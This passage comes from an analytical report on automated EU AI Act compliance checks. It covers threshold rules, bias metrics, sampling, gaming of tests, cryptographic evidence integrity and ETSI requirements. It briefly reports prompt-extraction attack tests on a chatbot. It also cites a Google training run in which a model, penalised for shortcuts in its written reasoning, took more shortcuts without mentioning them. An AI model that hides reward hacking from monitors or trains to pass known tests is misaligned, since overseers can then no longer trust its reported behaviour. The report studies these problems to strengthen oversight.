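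The study puts an hour of a notified body's time at €300 to €400 and an hour of the provider's own staff time at €32, so any time the assessors save is valuable. But providers will benefit only if fees fall. Renda and colleagues expected high prices in the early years, with few notified bodies and many applicants, and in 2025 Commission staff still saw a risk that too few would be available when the rules start to apply. A notified body with a long waiting list has little reason to lower its fees, even if it works faster.

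Providers that assess their own systems pay no audit fee. Public authorities have to read these providers' records when they investigate, and taxpayers pay for the staff and equipment.

### One pipeline for many systems

A large bank might have models for mortgages, credit cards and car loans, all of which need the same kinds of checks. If the models share a pipeline, the bank can spread the setup cost over more audits, even if each model has only one a year. The bank saves less if it has to repeat more of the work for each model.

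Suppose that 350 of the 400 hypothetical setup hours are shared and each model needs another 50, while annual upkeep takes 50 shared hours plus 10 per model. If each model is audited once a year, the pipeline saves time once the bank has seven models. Suppose instead that each model needs 100 hours of setup and 20 of upkeep, with the totals for a single model unchanged. The bank would then need 211 models to save time, because each additional model adds about 53 hours of work a year and saves 54.

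The published demonstrations do not show which case is more realistic. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues used the same software for credit scoring and medical imaging and changed mainly the file of controls. But choosing the metrics and limits takes expert knowledge, and they do not report how long this took. Paul and Nandy needed different test material for their two systems, a chatbot and a marketing system. They tried to extract the chatbot's instructions, and they tested the marketing system with 150 prompts designed to produce claims that were technically true but misleading. Three credit models in one bank should have more in common than these two systems do.

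Small companies could share a pipeline. Participants in Renda and colleagues' workshop suggested common platforms for quality management, and representatives of small firms wanted the same for testing and legal advice. A supplier could also do the work for its customers. If forty banks buy the same credit model and use it unchanged, the supplier can produce the evidence about the model's training once, which Renda and colleagues considered cheaper than having each buyer seek its own certificate. A bank that retrains the model on its own borrowers loses part of that saving, because a notified body would probably want to examine both the supplier's data and the bank's.

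## Whether a passed check shows compliance

An automated check is useful only if passing it is some evidence that a system meets the legal requirement. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which is roughly the ability to keep working properly despite errors, faults and attacks. Before a program can test for that, someone has to decide what to measure and what number is good enough.

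Guidance mostly leaves this decision to providers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) contains a compliance checklist for software that assesses job applicants. One item is the question "To what numerical threshold does the appropriate level of robustness correspond?", which the provider has to answer. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) points out that words such as "suitable" and "effective" leave providers to devise and justify their own measures. Harmonised standards could narrow the choice, but *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes major uncertainty about how detailed they will be.

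### From "appropriate" to a number

Paul and Nandy propose a rule for choosing the number in *Governance-as-Code*:

```
threshold = max(floor, claimed baseline − tolerated loss)
```

The floor is the minimum for the field, which the provider takes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The claimed baseline is the level of robustness the provider states in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is how far the system may fall below that level.

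Suppose a bank tests a chatbot with a set of attacks, and the chatbot withstands 92% of them. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Floor | Claimed baseline | Tolerated loss | Threshold | Result at 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 3 points | 94% | Fail |
| 90% | 97% | 8 points | 90% | Pass |
| 90% | 93% | 3 points | 90% | Pass |
| 95% | 93% | 3 points | 95% | Fail |

The chatbot is the same in every row. A bank that claims 93% instead of 97% gets an easier test, so the rule holds providers to their promises but also gives them a reason to promise less. Only the floor limits this. The software also checks that the threshold is no lower than the floor, but any threshold that comes from the formula already meets that condition, so the check is useful only if someone has entered a threshold by hand.

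People also choose the attacks. A bank could raise its score by adding fifty that its chatbot easily resists. It also has to decide whether a partial leak of the chatbot's hidden instructions counts as a failure, and whether such a leak matters as much as dangerous financial advice. Setting the minimum score also requires judgement. Paul and Nandy suggest HELM, a broad set of tests for language models, as one possible source, but somebody would have to work out what a HELM score implies for attacks on a bank's chatbot.

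Paul and Nandy's own example shows how easily a threshold can become ambiguous. The threshold is the minimum share of attacks that the system must withstand, but the paper reports that the success rates of attacks on the real chatbot, 23% for hidden instructions and 8% for forbidden advice, both "exceeded" it. Presumably Paul and Nandy mean that the chatbot withstood too few attacks, at 77% and 92%, but a reader can't confirm this because they don't give the threshold. The 92% is also uncertain. If it comes from all 200 attacks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 96%, which includes both floors in the table.

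### Eight stand-ins for bias

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases". Paul and Nandy look for bias in how a chatbot words its answers, measuring eight features of the text.

| Feature | What the software measures |
|---|---|
| Favourability of the advice | Positive or negative sentiment |
| Framing of risk | Words of caution relative to words of opportunity |
| Hedging | How often words such as "may" and "perhaps" occur |
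| Strength of the recommendation | Number of direct instructions |
| Reading level | School grade on the Flesch–Kincaid scale |
| Density of claims | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Qualification | How often disclaimers or refusals occur |
| Specificity | Explicit figures in the answer |

The software sends the same request many times, changing one detail about the customer, such as age band, income, nationality or implied gender. It then tests whether any feature differs between the groups by more than chance would explain. If the tests were independent, running eight at the usual 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about 34% of the time, so the software applies the Holm correction, which sets a stricter limit for each test. The control passes only if no feature shows a significant difference.

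With 500 queries, the chatbot failed on three of the eight features. The largest differences were in how it framed risk and how strong its recommendations were. A manual reviewer who read a few dozen answers could easily miss these differences.

A pass is harder to interpret, because a small test often misses a real difference. Suppose a chatbot adds a disclaimer to 30% of its answers to older customers and 20% of its answers to younger ones. A test with 50 answers per group would usually miss this gap, while a test with 500 per group would usually detect it. A provider that tests less is therefore more likely to pass, unless the control sets a minimum number of queries.

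Some differences in a chatbot's answers are also appropriate. A chatbot should probably be more cautious when a customer on a low income asks about a large loan. A chatbot could also recommend a more expensive loan to one group in the same tone and still pass the check on all eight features. Paul and Nandy accept that their measures will miss biases of this kind.

### Four gender ratios for the same borrowers

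The credit-scoring run has a simpler fairness control, which requires a disparate impact ratio above 0.80 for gender. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report a ratio of 0.818, which passes. But they also give "positive rates" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and the ratio of those rates is 0.787, which would fail.

The rates describe the wrong outcome. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 109 defaults among the 310 women in the dataset and 191 among the 690 men. These counts give the rates of 35.16% and 27.68%, so the "positive rate" is the share of bad risks. Disparate impact should compare the shares of good risks, which are 64.8% for women (201 of 310) and 72.3% for men (499 of 690). Dividing the first share by the second gives 0.897, which passes comfortably.

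This mistake is easy to make. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) prints the same counts with the headings for good and bad risks swapped. In AIF360, a software library of fairness metrics, the user sets which label counts as positive, and the library always divides the disadvantaged group's rate of positive labels by the advantaged group's, even when the result is above 1. If a developer set "bad risk" as the positive label, the result would be 1.27, and it would rise if more women defaulted.

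| Calculation | Ratio | Result at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio in the published results | 0.818 | Pass |
| Bad risks, men's share ÷ women's | 0.787 | Fail |
| Good risks, women's share ÷ men's | 0.897 | Pass |
| Bad risks, women's share ÷ men's | 1.270 | Pass |

None of the three calculations from the group rates produces the published 0.818. The likely explanation is in Venturalítica's *Full Lifecycle*, a walk-through that prints the same figure. Its code takes "gender" from a column that combines sex with marital status. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the dataset, lists five categories for that column, including "male: divorced/separated" and "male: single". In the data file, 30 of the 50 divorced or separated men are good risks (60%), as are 402 of the 548 single men (73.4%). These are the lowest and highest rates in the column, and dividing the first by the second gives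 0.818, so the gender control almost certainly compared two groups of men.

Even 0.897 is not a reliable comparison of women and men. *South German Credit* (2019), the repository's corrected version of the data, explains that single men share a code with women who are or have been married. Nobody can therefore recover the borrowers' sex from this column, and some of the 310 "women" may be single men.

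The sample also contains a far higher share of bad risks than the bank's real loans did. If it were reweighted so that 5% of borrowers defaulted, the ratio of good risks between the groups would rise from 0.897 to about 0.98, even though each group would contain the same borrowers.

The failed age control has a similar problem. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* separates borrowers aged 25 to 60 from everyone else. With the paper's headings corrected, 71.6% of one group and 63.4% of the other are good risks, a ratio of 0.886, which would easily pass the limit of 0.50. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses four age bands. The run's ratio of 0.286 is low enough to suggest that Venturalítica's software compared single years of age. If so, the only failure in the run reflects the grouping more than how older borrowers fared.

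The results file met NIST's format rules despite all this, because those rules don't test whether "gender" means gender.

Even if the data were correct, this might not be the right metric. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) applies several measures, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, to 20,000 applications to a lender in Southern Europe. Demographic parity compares the model's approval rates across groups, and equal opportunity compares those rates only among people who would repay.

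If the gender labels in the German data are accurate, a model that predicted every outcome correctly would approve 64.8% of women and 72.3% of men. It would have a 7.5-point gap on demographic parity but none on equal opportunity. Someone has to decide which measure fits the legal duty. Even then, the course text *Group Fairness Metrics* warns that satisfying a metric does not directly imply legal compliance.

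### Are fifty reviewed answers a day enough?

The chatbot in *Governance-as-Code* gives 12,000 answers a day, and the company's staff reviewed 50 of them. The software calculated how many they would need to review to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence, and it flagged 50 as "far short". The paper doesn't give the required number or the formula, and "detect" could mean several things.

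It could mean that reviewers see at least one faulty answer on a day when 5% of answers are faulty. The chance that all of n answers are fine is 0.95 to the power n, which falls below 5% at n = 59. With 50 answers, the reviewers have a 92% chance of seeing a fault, only slightly less than the 95% chance they would have with 59.

"Detect" could also mean that reviewers estimate the share of faulty answers to within five percentage points. The standard formula is

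```
n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.05²
```

where p is the true share of faulty answers. If p is about 5%, reviewers need 73 answers. If they want a sample that is large enough whatever p turns out to be, they have to assume the worst case of 50% and review 385. Only then does "far short" seem fair.

At 50 answers a day, the team reviews 100 in two days and 400 in eight, so it would meet any of these targets if the company could wait about a week to find a problem. The calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every faulty answer. If they miss one in five, the smallest target rises from 59 to 74.

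Paul and Nandy express the shortfall as a percentage, 0.4% of all answers, but the percentage hardly matters because a random sample of 50 gives almost the same information about 12,000 answers as about 120,000. If a control required reviewers to read 5% of all answers, this company would have to review 600 a day, while a company with 200 answers a day would have to review only 10, which is much too few.

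### What a program can't settle

These checks matter only after somebody has decided which rules apply. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues classify their CT-scan model as high-risk under point 5(a) of Annex III, which they describe as covering safety components in medical devices. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for public benefits and services, including healthcare. Medical devices belong under Annex I. A hospital that relied on the paper would prepare for December 2027 instead of August 2028 and might plan for the wrong kind of conformity assessment. The software would not detect this error, even if all 37 rows of test results were correct.

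*Governance-as-Code* has a similar problem with its marketing system. Paul and Nandy treat it as a limited-risk system, but three of the four problems they report concern Articles 10, 11 and 15, which bind only high-risk systems. The fourth, a missing machine-readable mark on generated text, concerns a rule that does apply to this kind of system. The manual auditors reported the same four problems, so comparing their findings with the software's could not reveal the mistake. Paul and Nandy state that their software takes the risk classification as given because it is a legal judgement.

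*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists 66 ways to verify compliance with the Act and labels each as either a test of the system or a check on processes and safeguards. Only 13 are tests. The other 53 include confirming that the company has assigned responsibilities, that managers have issued a quality policy and that users can contest a decision. Software can help with some of these, for instance by showing that documents have version histories, but it can't determine from a quality policy whether anyone follows it.

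All seven of their methods for human oversight are in the larger group. One is to confirm that a person can take control of the system at any time. A program could test whether the override button works, but not whether loan officers would press it. *Governance-as-Code* can pause an action until a person approves it, log the approval and compare the length of the queue with the number of reviewers. If the log shows that an officer approved 300 loans in a row after four seconds each, there is good reason to suspect that the officer didn't review them properly. But the log can't show whether an officer who took two minutes over each loan spent that time thinking about the application.

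A bank could learn more by slipping applications with deliberately wrong scores into the queue and counting how many the officers catch. Software could run this test and record the result, but people would have to design convincing errors and decide what catch rate makes oversight "effective".

### Benchmarks and AI judges

Controls often rely on public benchmarks for their definitions, so errors in a benchmark carry over into the compliance evidence. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, found that researchers were still extracting sex from the German credit records years after the correction. It also reports that the dataset's codes for foreign workers are reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany appear to be German. A control on nationality would treat the majority as the minority, and its ratio would still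 look normal.

The loans also date from 1973 to 1975. To support a claim about today's applicants, the bank would need recent data of its own and someone to check what each column means.

Language models might take over some of this work, since they can read both the numbers and the explanations. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how closely language models' judgements of compliance with the AI Act match those of legal experts. Its developers generated the sample cases with a language model, and the experts annotated them. The paper reports both promise and limitations in the leading models of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

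Even a perfect score on the test would show only that a model reads a compliance case as the experts do, not that the description in it is true. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues print both 0.818 and 0.787, so today's models could probably spot that they can't both be the gender ratio. But a model would also need the code and the dataset's documentation to find out that "gender" included marital status. An AI judge that can open those files would be far more useful than one that only reads the provider's summary.

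An AI judge also has to interpret "appropriate". If it finds that 92% is robust enough without stating a threshold, the provider again has an unexplained judgement. Having the judge propose a threshold and give reasons, for a person to accept or reject, would at least put the decision on record.

### Training to pass

When a failed check can block a release, developers have a strong reason to work on whatever the check measures. Often this is exactly what the rule is for. In the credit-scoring run, the developers gave each borrower a weight in training that depended on gender and credit outcome:

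```
weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)
```

With the counts for women and men above, a woman who is a good risk gets a weight of 0.31 × 0.70 / 0.201, or about 1.08, and a woman who is a bad risk gets 0.85. The weights remove the statistical link between gender and outcome from the training data. After training, the gap in approval rates between women and men was 1.2 percentage points, below the limit of 10.

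But the developers had targeted this measure directly, so the small gap is weak evidence that the model is fair in other respects. The model could still treat single mothers badly, for example, if better results for other women offset theirs in the average.

Attack tests are easier to game. If developers know the 200 attacks in advance, they can train the chatbot to refuse those 200, and its score will rise even if slightly different attacks still work. An assessor can guard against this by keeping some attacks secret and replacing them regularly, but this secrecy conflicts with the aim of publishing controls in full so that every provider can run them.

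*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives an example of what such pressure can do to a model. In one training run, engineers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A control that counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement. A training penalty acts on a model far more directly than a check before release, but developers who retrain a model until it passes such a check create a slower version of the same pressure.

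### The case for declared thresholds

Defenders of automated checks can reply that human auditors make all of these choices too, and rarely write them down. An auditor who reads the bank's test report and calls the model "sufficiently robust" has also applied a threshold. Paul and Nandy want such choices recorded instead of "hidden inside an auditor's head". Their software stores the floor, the baseline and the tolerated loss with their sources, so an assessor can dispute any of them.

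The gender control supports this argument. Outsiders can trace its error because Cilla Ugarte and colleagues published the group rates and Venturalítica published its code. If an auditor had written only "no significant gender disparity", nobody could have recalculated the result. An auditor working by hand could have misread the same column, and the mistake would probably have gone unnoticed.

Recording the threshold is not enough, though. In the gender control, the 0.80 threshold and the US hiring rule it came from were both visible, but there were problems with which outcome counted as favourable and how borrowers were assigned to groups. A threshold can also be recorded without a reason, as the 0.50 for age was, and Venturalítica's policy guide allows such controls.

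Paul and Nandy recognise the danger of "misplaced confidence" and warn that a pass covers only the criteria coded into the software. For the gender control, a more useful record would name the favourable outcome, define the groups and give the four counts behind the ratio (201 of 310 and 499 of 690). An assessor could then recalculate the ratio quickly and spend the remaining time checking whether those 310 people were women.

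## Whether the record is authentic and complete

An assessor who recalculates a ratio from the bank's file still has to trust the file. A trustworthy record has four properties, and it can have any of them without the others:

- **Unaltered**: nobody changed the record after the pipeline wrote it.
- **True when written**: the test really ran and gave the recorded result.
- **Complete**: the provider left out no runs that went badly.
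- **Matched**: the system that the provider tested is the one its customers use.

The credit model's accuracy is 0.795. If an employee changes the recorded figure to 0.895 a month later, the record has been altered. If the employee enters 0.895 before first saving the file, the record is unaltered but false. If the bank files only its best result, the record is incomplete. If the bank then scores its applicants with a different model, even a true and complete record doesn't describe the system the bank is using.

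### What hashes, signatures and logs secure

A hash reveals a later change to a file only if somebody outside the company has a copy of the hash. The software of Cilla Ugarte and colleagues saves the hashes of the data and the model in the same local folder as the test results. An employee with access to that folder could replace a data file and its hash together, and an auditor who compared the two would find a match. Ugarte and colleagues call the evidence "independently verifiable by an auditor", but they describe no signature, outside timestamp or log of all runs.

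A digital signature is a code that the bank calculates from a file using a secret key. Anyone can check it with the bank's public key. If an outsider changes the file, the signature no longer matches it, and the bank can't easily deny having issued the original. But the bank can edit its own file and sign it again.

A trusted timestamp makes this harder. The bank sends the file's hash to an outside service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. The bank can't later produce a different file with the same stamp. The times in an ordinary results file don't give this protection, because the bank controls the clock.

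An append-only log links the records to each other:

```
entry 1 = hash(record 1)
entry 2 = hash(record 2 + entry 1)
entry 3 = hash(record 3 + entry 2)
```

If the bank edits or deletes record 2, entry 2 and every entry after it change, so an outsider who kept only the latest entry would notice.

| Method | Unaltered | True when written | Complete | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash with an outside copy | Yes | No | No | Only if someone also hashes the model in use |
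| Provider's signature | Against outsiders | No | No | No |
| Trusted timestamp | From the time of the stamp | No | No | No |
| Append-only log with outside copies | Yes | No | Only for runs that reach the log | No |

None of the four methods can detect a false figure that the bank enters at the start.

### Ten runs and one report

Some tests give a different result each time, because a chatbot chooses its words partly by chance. Suppose a control requires a chatbot to withstand 95% of 200 attacks, and this one withstands a little over 93% on average. It will reach 95% by luck in about one run in five. If the bank runs the test n times, the chance of at least one pass is

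```
1 − 0.8^n
```

| Runs | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 14 | 96% |

The bank can then file the run that passed, with a genuine hash, signature and timestamp. An engineer can have the same effect on the record without intending fraud, by assuming that a failed run was a glitch and starting another.

Selective filing can make a pass almost worthless as evidence. Suppose half of all chatbots are sound and pass a test 95% of the time, while the other half pass 20% of the time. If every provider runs the test once and files the result, a chatbot that passes has an 83% chance of being sound. If every provider runs it ten times and files the best result, nearly all the sound chatbots pass, but so do 89% of the others. A chatbot with a pass then has a 53% chance of being sound, barely above the 50% chance before any testing.

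The remedy is to register every run before it starts, as medical researchers do with drug trials. The bank sends an outside log the hashes of the model, the test data and the controls, and receives a number. After the run, it adds the result under that number. A run without one counts as a failure unless the bank can explain why the result is missing. Until the result is added, the log holds only hashes, so registration needn't reveal trade secrets.

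An assessor who can see all ten runs can also combine them into one test of 2,000 attacks. Luck affects the result of a test that large much less, so the chance that this chatbot reaches 95% drops to about one in a thousand.

Registration doesn't stop the bank from rehearsing in private. If each registered run is random, rehearsing with the same chatbot doesn't help, because the next run still has a one-in-five chance. But software usually generates its random numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. The bank could try many seeds privately and register a run that uses a lucky one, so an outsider has to supply the seed after registration. The bank could also rehearse with different versions of the chatbot and keep the one that happens to suit the test, which is another reason to keep some attacks secret.

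### Evidence from pollution monitors

In China, machines took over air pollution reporting from people who had a reason to make the figures look better. Local officials could once adjust readings before the central government saw them. The government then automated the monitoring stations, on different dates in different cities. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the reported figures just before and just after each change.

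Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The air is unlikely to have become dirtier in each city on the day of the change, so the earlier figures were probably too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that people had been relying on the old numbers. In the bank's case, having a program record 0.795 automatically removes an opportunity for someone to enter a more favourable figure.

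Automatic readings can still mislead. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from automatic monitors at coal-fired power plants with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide. The monitors recorded a drop in emissions after stricter limits took effect in July 2014, but the satellite data did not confirm it in the regions with the toughest limits. Plants under the most pressure may have interfered with their monitors, although a satellite measures the gas over a wide area and can't perfectly isolate one chimney.

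The two studies differ in who controlled the instrument. Readings from the city stations bypassed local officials, while the chimney monitors stood on the premises of the companies they were meant to check. A compliance pipeline is more like the chimney monitors, because it runs on the provider's computers and the provider's engineers configure it. It also has no separate check like the satellite, unless an assessor tests the system independently.

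### Hardware attestation

One way to take control of the instrument away from the provider is to run the test where the provider can't interfere. Some processors have a protected area, known as an enclave or trusted execution environment, that is designed to keep out even the computer's owner. In hardware attestation, the processor signs a statement of which program the enclave is running, with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply this to tests of language models. For a bank's chatbot, it would work as follows:

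1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. The processor signs a statement that contains the program's hash and the key.
3. The bank and the auditor check the statement. The bank encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test, so neither sees the other's files.
4. The enclave decrypts the files, hashes them and runs the test.
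5. The processor signs a second statement, which ties the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the result. The enclave posts it to a public log.
6. When the chatbot goes into use, another enclave loads the model and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, it stops. If they match, each customer can get a signed statement with the answer.

The fourth and fifth steps make it very hard to file an invented result, and the sixth links the tested model to the one in use. The method also helps with completeness, because the auditor has to encrypt the test again for each new enclave and can therefore count the runs. Schnabl and colleagues do not defend against someone shutting the process down, so a bank that controls the machine might be able to stop a run before the result appears, although the auditor would still know that the run had started.

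Their prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics chip, which such models normally run on, and processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure matches the $2.61 price of an ordinary processor without an enclave.

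Running a single test in the enclave is affordable. If each of 200 attacks takes 500 tokens, the test costs $5.80 and lasts about 15 hours. Running the chatbot there every day, with 12,000 answers of the same length, would need about 38 such machines and cost around $350 a day instead of $7. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected graphics chips to bring the extra cost down to as little as five times.

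Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, storing each parameter in 4 bits. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version. An enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, and the researchers treat the test of the copy as a valid approximation. But the scores differ by 7.5 percentage points, so a bank that serves the full model should not present the copy's score as the full model's.

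*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) extends attestation to the training run. The software can certify a training dataset's make-up, a model's training on that dataset, the model's accuracy or fairness on a test set, and the link between one input and one output. A bank could combine these certifications to show that an applicant's score came from a model with a certified accuracy.

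The paper's experiments used models with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters. If the work already runs in an enclave, certifying training or an accuracy test adds little time. Certification added about an eighth of a second to the longest training run, which took 59 hours, and at most 0.35% to accuracy tests. It added 39% to 3,955% to single predictions, because the processor needs about 30 milliseconds to sign a statement and a small model needs less than one to make a prediction. Attesting a software key once and signing each prediction with that key is faster. The paper's table gives the extra time for this method as 0.17% to 1.17%, but calculating it from the times in the table gives 17% to 117%.

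Everyone involved still has to trust the hardware's maker, which in the chatbot prototype was Amazon's cloud division. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, for instance by observing their memory traffic. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers. A cheat would then have to break every enclave to fake the result, but the model would be more exposed because breaking any one of them would be enough to leak it.

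### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. The bank proves that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. Suppose it wants to prove that its approved credit model produced an applicant's score:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to the model, such as a hash, so that it can't switch models later.
2. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. For steps that don't fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, it uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
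3. The bank runs the calculation and keeps every intermediate value. The values have to satisfy a set of equations, one for each step.
4. The software packs the values into polynomials and commits to them.
5. The verifier checks the polynomials at a few random points. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false step almost certainly shows up.

In practice, the software derives the random points from a hash of the commitments. The bank can then produce the proof on its own, and anyone can check it months later.

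Division shows how a calculation turns into equations. The system can't divide directly, so the bank supplies the answer and the verifier's equations test it. To prove that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, the bank has to find a remainder r that satisfies

```
2a + c = 2c × b + r,   with r at least 0 and less than 2c
```

For 17 divided by 5, the left side is 39. The correct rounded answer, 3, leaves a remainder of 9, which is allowed because it is less than 10. If the bank claimed 4, the remainder would be −1, and if it claimed 2, the remainder would be 19, so both claims would fail. This rule comes from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), whose method needed precise rounding to prove that a model had been trained as described.

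In ZkAudit, the provider commits to the training data and proves each training step. An auditor can then request any calculation on the hidden data or model, and the provider returns the answer with a proof. An outside source of random numbers can set the order of the training data, so the provider can't choose an order that suits it.

Proving one training step on one picture took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, for a model of about 3.5 million parameters. At that rate, proving one pass through 1,020 pictures would take one machine 13 to 93 hours. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds.

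The cost of an audit depended mostly on whether it involved training. Checking whether a film recommender suppressed a particular film cost $0.42 for a rough estimate and $10.59 for a more precise one. A check that compared two complete training runs cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report a cost of $108 for a check for demographic differences, but they ran it on pictures of flowers, so we can't use that result to judge how such a check would work on people.

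Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, come closest to the bank's case. They proved single predictions by a small neural network, with about 7,800 parameters, on the same German credit data. Each proof took 0.15 seconds to check and 0.74 seconds to produce, about 110,000 times as long as the 6.7-microsecond prediction itself. That is fast enough for an auditor who questions one decision. Proving the scores of all 1,000 borrowers one at a time would take about 12 minutes.

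The proof covers a version of the model with rounded numbers, which can give slightly different results from the original. Most applicants would get the same decision from either version, but someone right at the cutoff could get a different one.

| Work | What it certifies | Largest model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Test result, in an enclave | 8 billion parameters, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a graphics chip |
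| Duddu and colleagues | Accuracy test, in an enclave | 14.7 million | At most 0.35% extra time |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Training step, by proof | About 3.5 million | 47.5 to 328 seconds per picture |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | Single prediction, by proof | 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds |

Full proofs are not yet feasible for large language models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive" and uses enclaves instead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says that training is much harder to prove than a prediction because it takes far longer and often involves randomness.

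A provider can save money by proving only a random sample of its answers. If the chatbot's provider proved one answer in 1,000, it would produce about 12 proofs a day. A provider that secretly used another model for half its answers would almost certainly get caught on the first day. If it used another model for only 1% of its answers, its chance of getting caught would be about 11% a day. The auditor has to pick the sample after the answers have gone out, because otherwise the provider could use the right model only when it expects a check.

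Another limit of proofs is that the bank could prove everything about the approved model and then use a different one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and compare it to Volkswagen, whose cars ran differently during emissions tests than on the road. To close the gap, the researchers suggest attesting the live service in an enclave or keeping a tamper-evident record of everything it does.

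### Whether the test data were suitable

None of these methods can show that the bank tested the right thing. If the credit-scoring run had taken place in an enclave, the processor would have signed the gender ratio of 0.818, even though the software had almost certainly compared two groups of men. The signature would prove only that this code produced this number from this file. Duddu and colleagues therefore rely on a separate certificate, in which a trusted organisation vouches for the quality of the data.

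The bank could also tamper with the data before it commits to them. If it deleted 40 of the 109 bad risks that the German dataset labels as women and then hashed the file, the share of good risks among women would rise from 65% to 74%. The ratio of the lower share to the higher, comparing women and men, would improve from 0.90 to 0.97. Every later hash, attestation and proof would still be correct. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data.

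Registration could help here too. If the bank's loan system sent the hash of each application to an outside log on the day it arrived, an auditor could later count the applications and notice that 40 were missing. Other checks still need a person. In Scaramuzza and colleagues' credit-scoring example, before issuing a certificate, the auditor has to check where the approved inputs came from and whether the statement the bank proved is the one the regulator needs.

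### What ETSI requires

ETSI, one of the three official European standards organisations, published a specification for continuous auditing of AI systems in January 2026. On integrity, ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) asks for these safeguards:

- The provider stores the results of every assessment, for a period it has to specify.
- It encrypts them and restricts access to authorised staff.
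- Each result has a version and a timestamp, and an auditor can trace it to the assessment and the settings that produced it.
- The provider identifies sources of uncertainty, including chance variation in the AI system.

The specification also mentions "integrity checks" but doesn't define them or require hashes, signatures, outside timestamps, an append-only log or the registration of runs. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the results, but the provider holds the key and could change the results.

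The duty to store every assessment gives some protection against selective filing, since the provider can't discard a failed assessment. But the provider also sets the scope and defines and oversees the measurements. Assessments take place when a new model goes into use and at set intervals afterwards. If the bank tries ten versions beforehand and releases the one that passes, the nine failures can stay out of the record.

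One of ETSI's examples is an assistant that summarises customer support tickets and must not leak personal details. A scan finds leaks in 0.3% of its outputs and log entries, below the limit of 0.5%, and the provider keeps the evidence for 180 days. Part of the scan covers a sample of outputs, but ETSI doesn't specify who draws the sample. An auditor who doubted the 0.3% figure would have to ask about this before the 180 days ran out.

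When certification depends on this evidence, ETSI makes the provider liable for the integrity of the evidence. Liability discourages fraud but doesn't help anyone detect it. Under the specification, an outside auditor verifies or formally accepts the provider's scope and measurements, so the auditor could refuse to accept them until the provider registers its runs with an outside log.

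## Whether frequent checks can take the place of dated audits

Even a true and complete record describes only the system that the pipeline tested, and the company may change that system the next day. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a web page by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, puts the usual gap between audits at six to twelve months. The advisory chatbot in *Governance-as-Code* shows how much can go wrong in far less time.

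### Three rebuilds in six weeks

The chatbot searches an index of 84,000 documents for relevant passages and bases its answers on them. The company rebuilds the index when the documents change. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the chatbot's hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented content, from 3.2% to 7.1%. Paul and Nandy measured both rates on the same 500 questions, so the first rate corresponds to 16 bad answers. The second would correspond to 35.5, so it is probably an average of several runs. A rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

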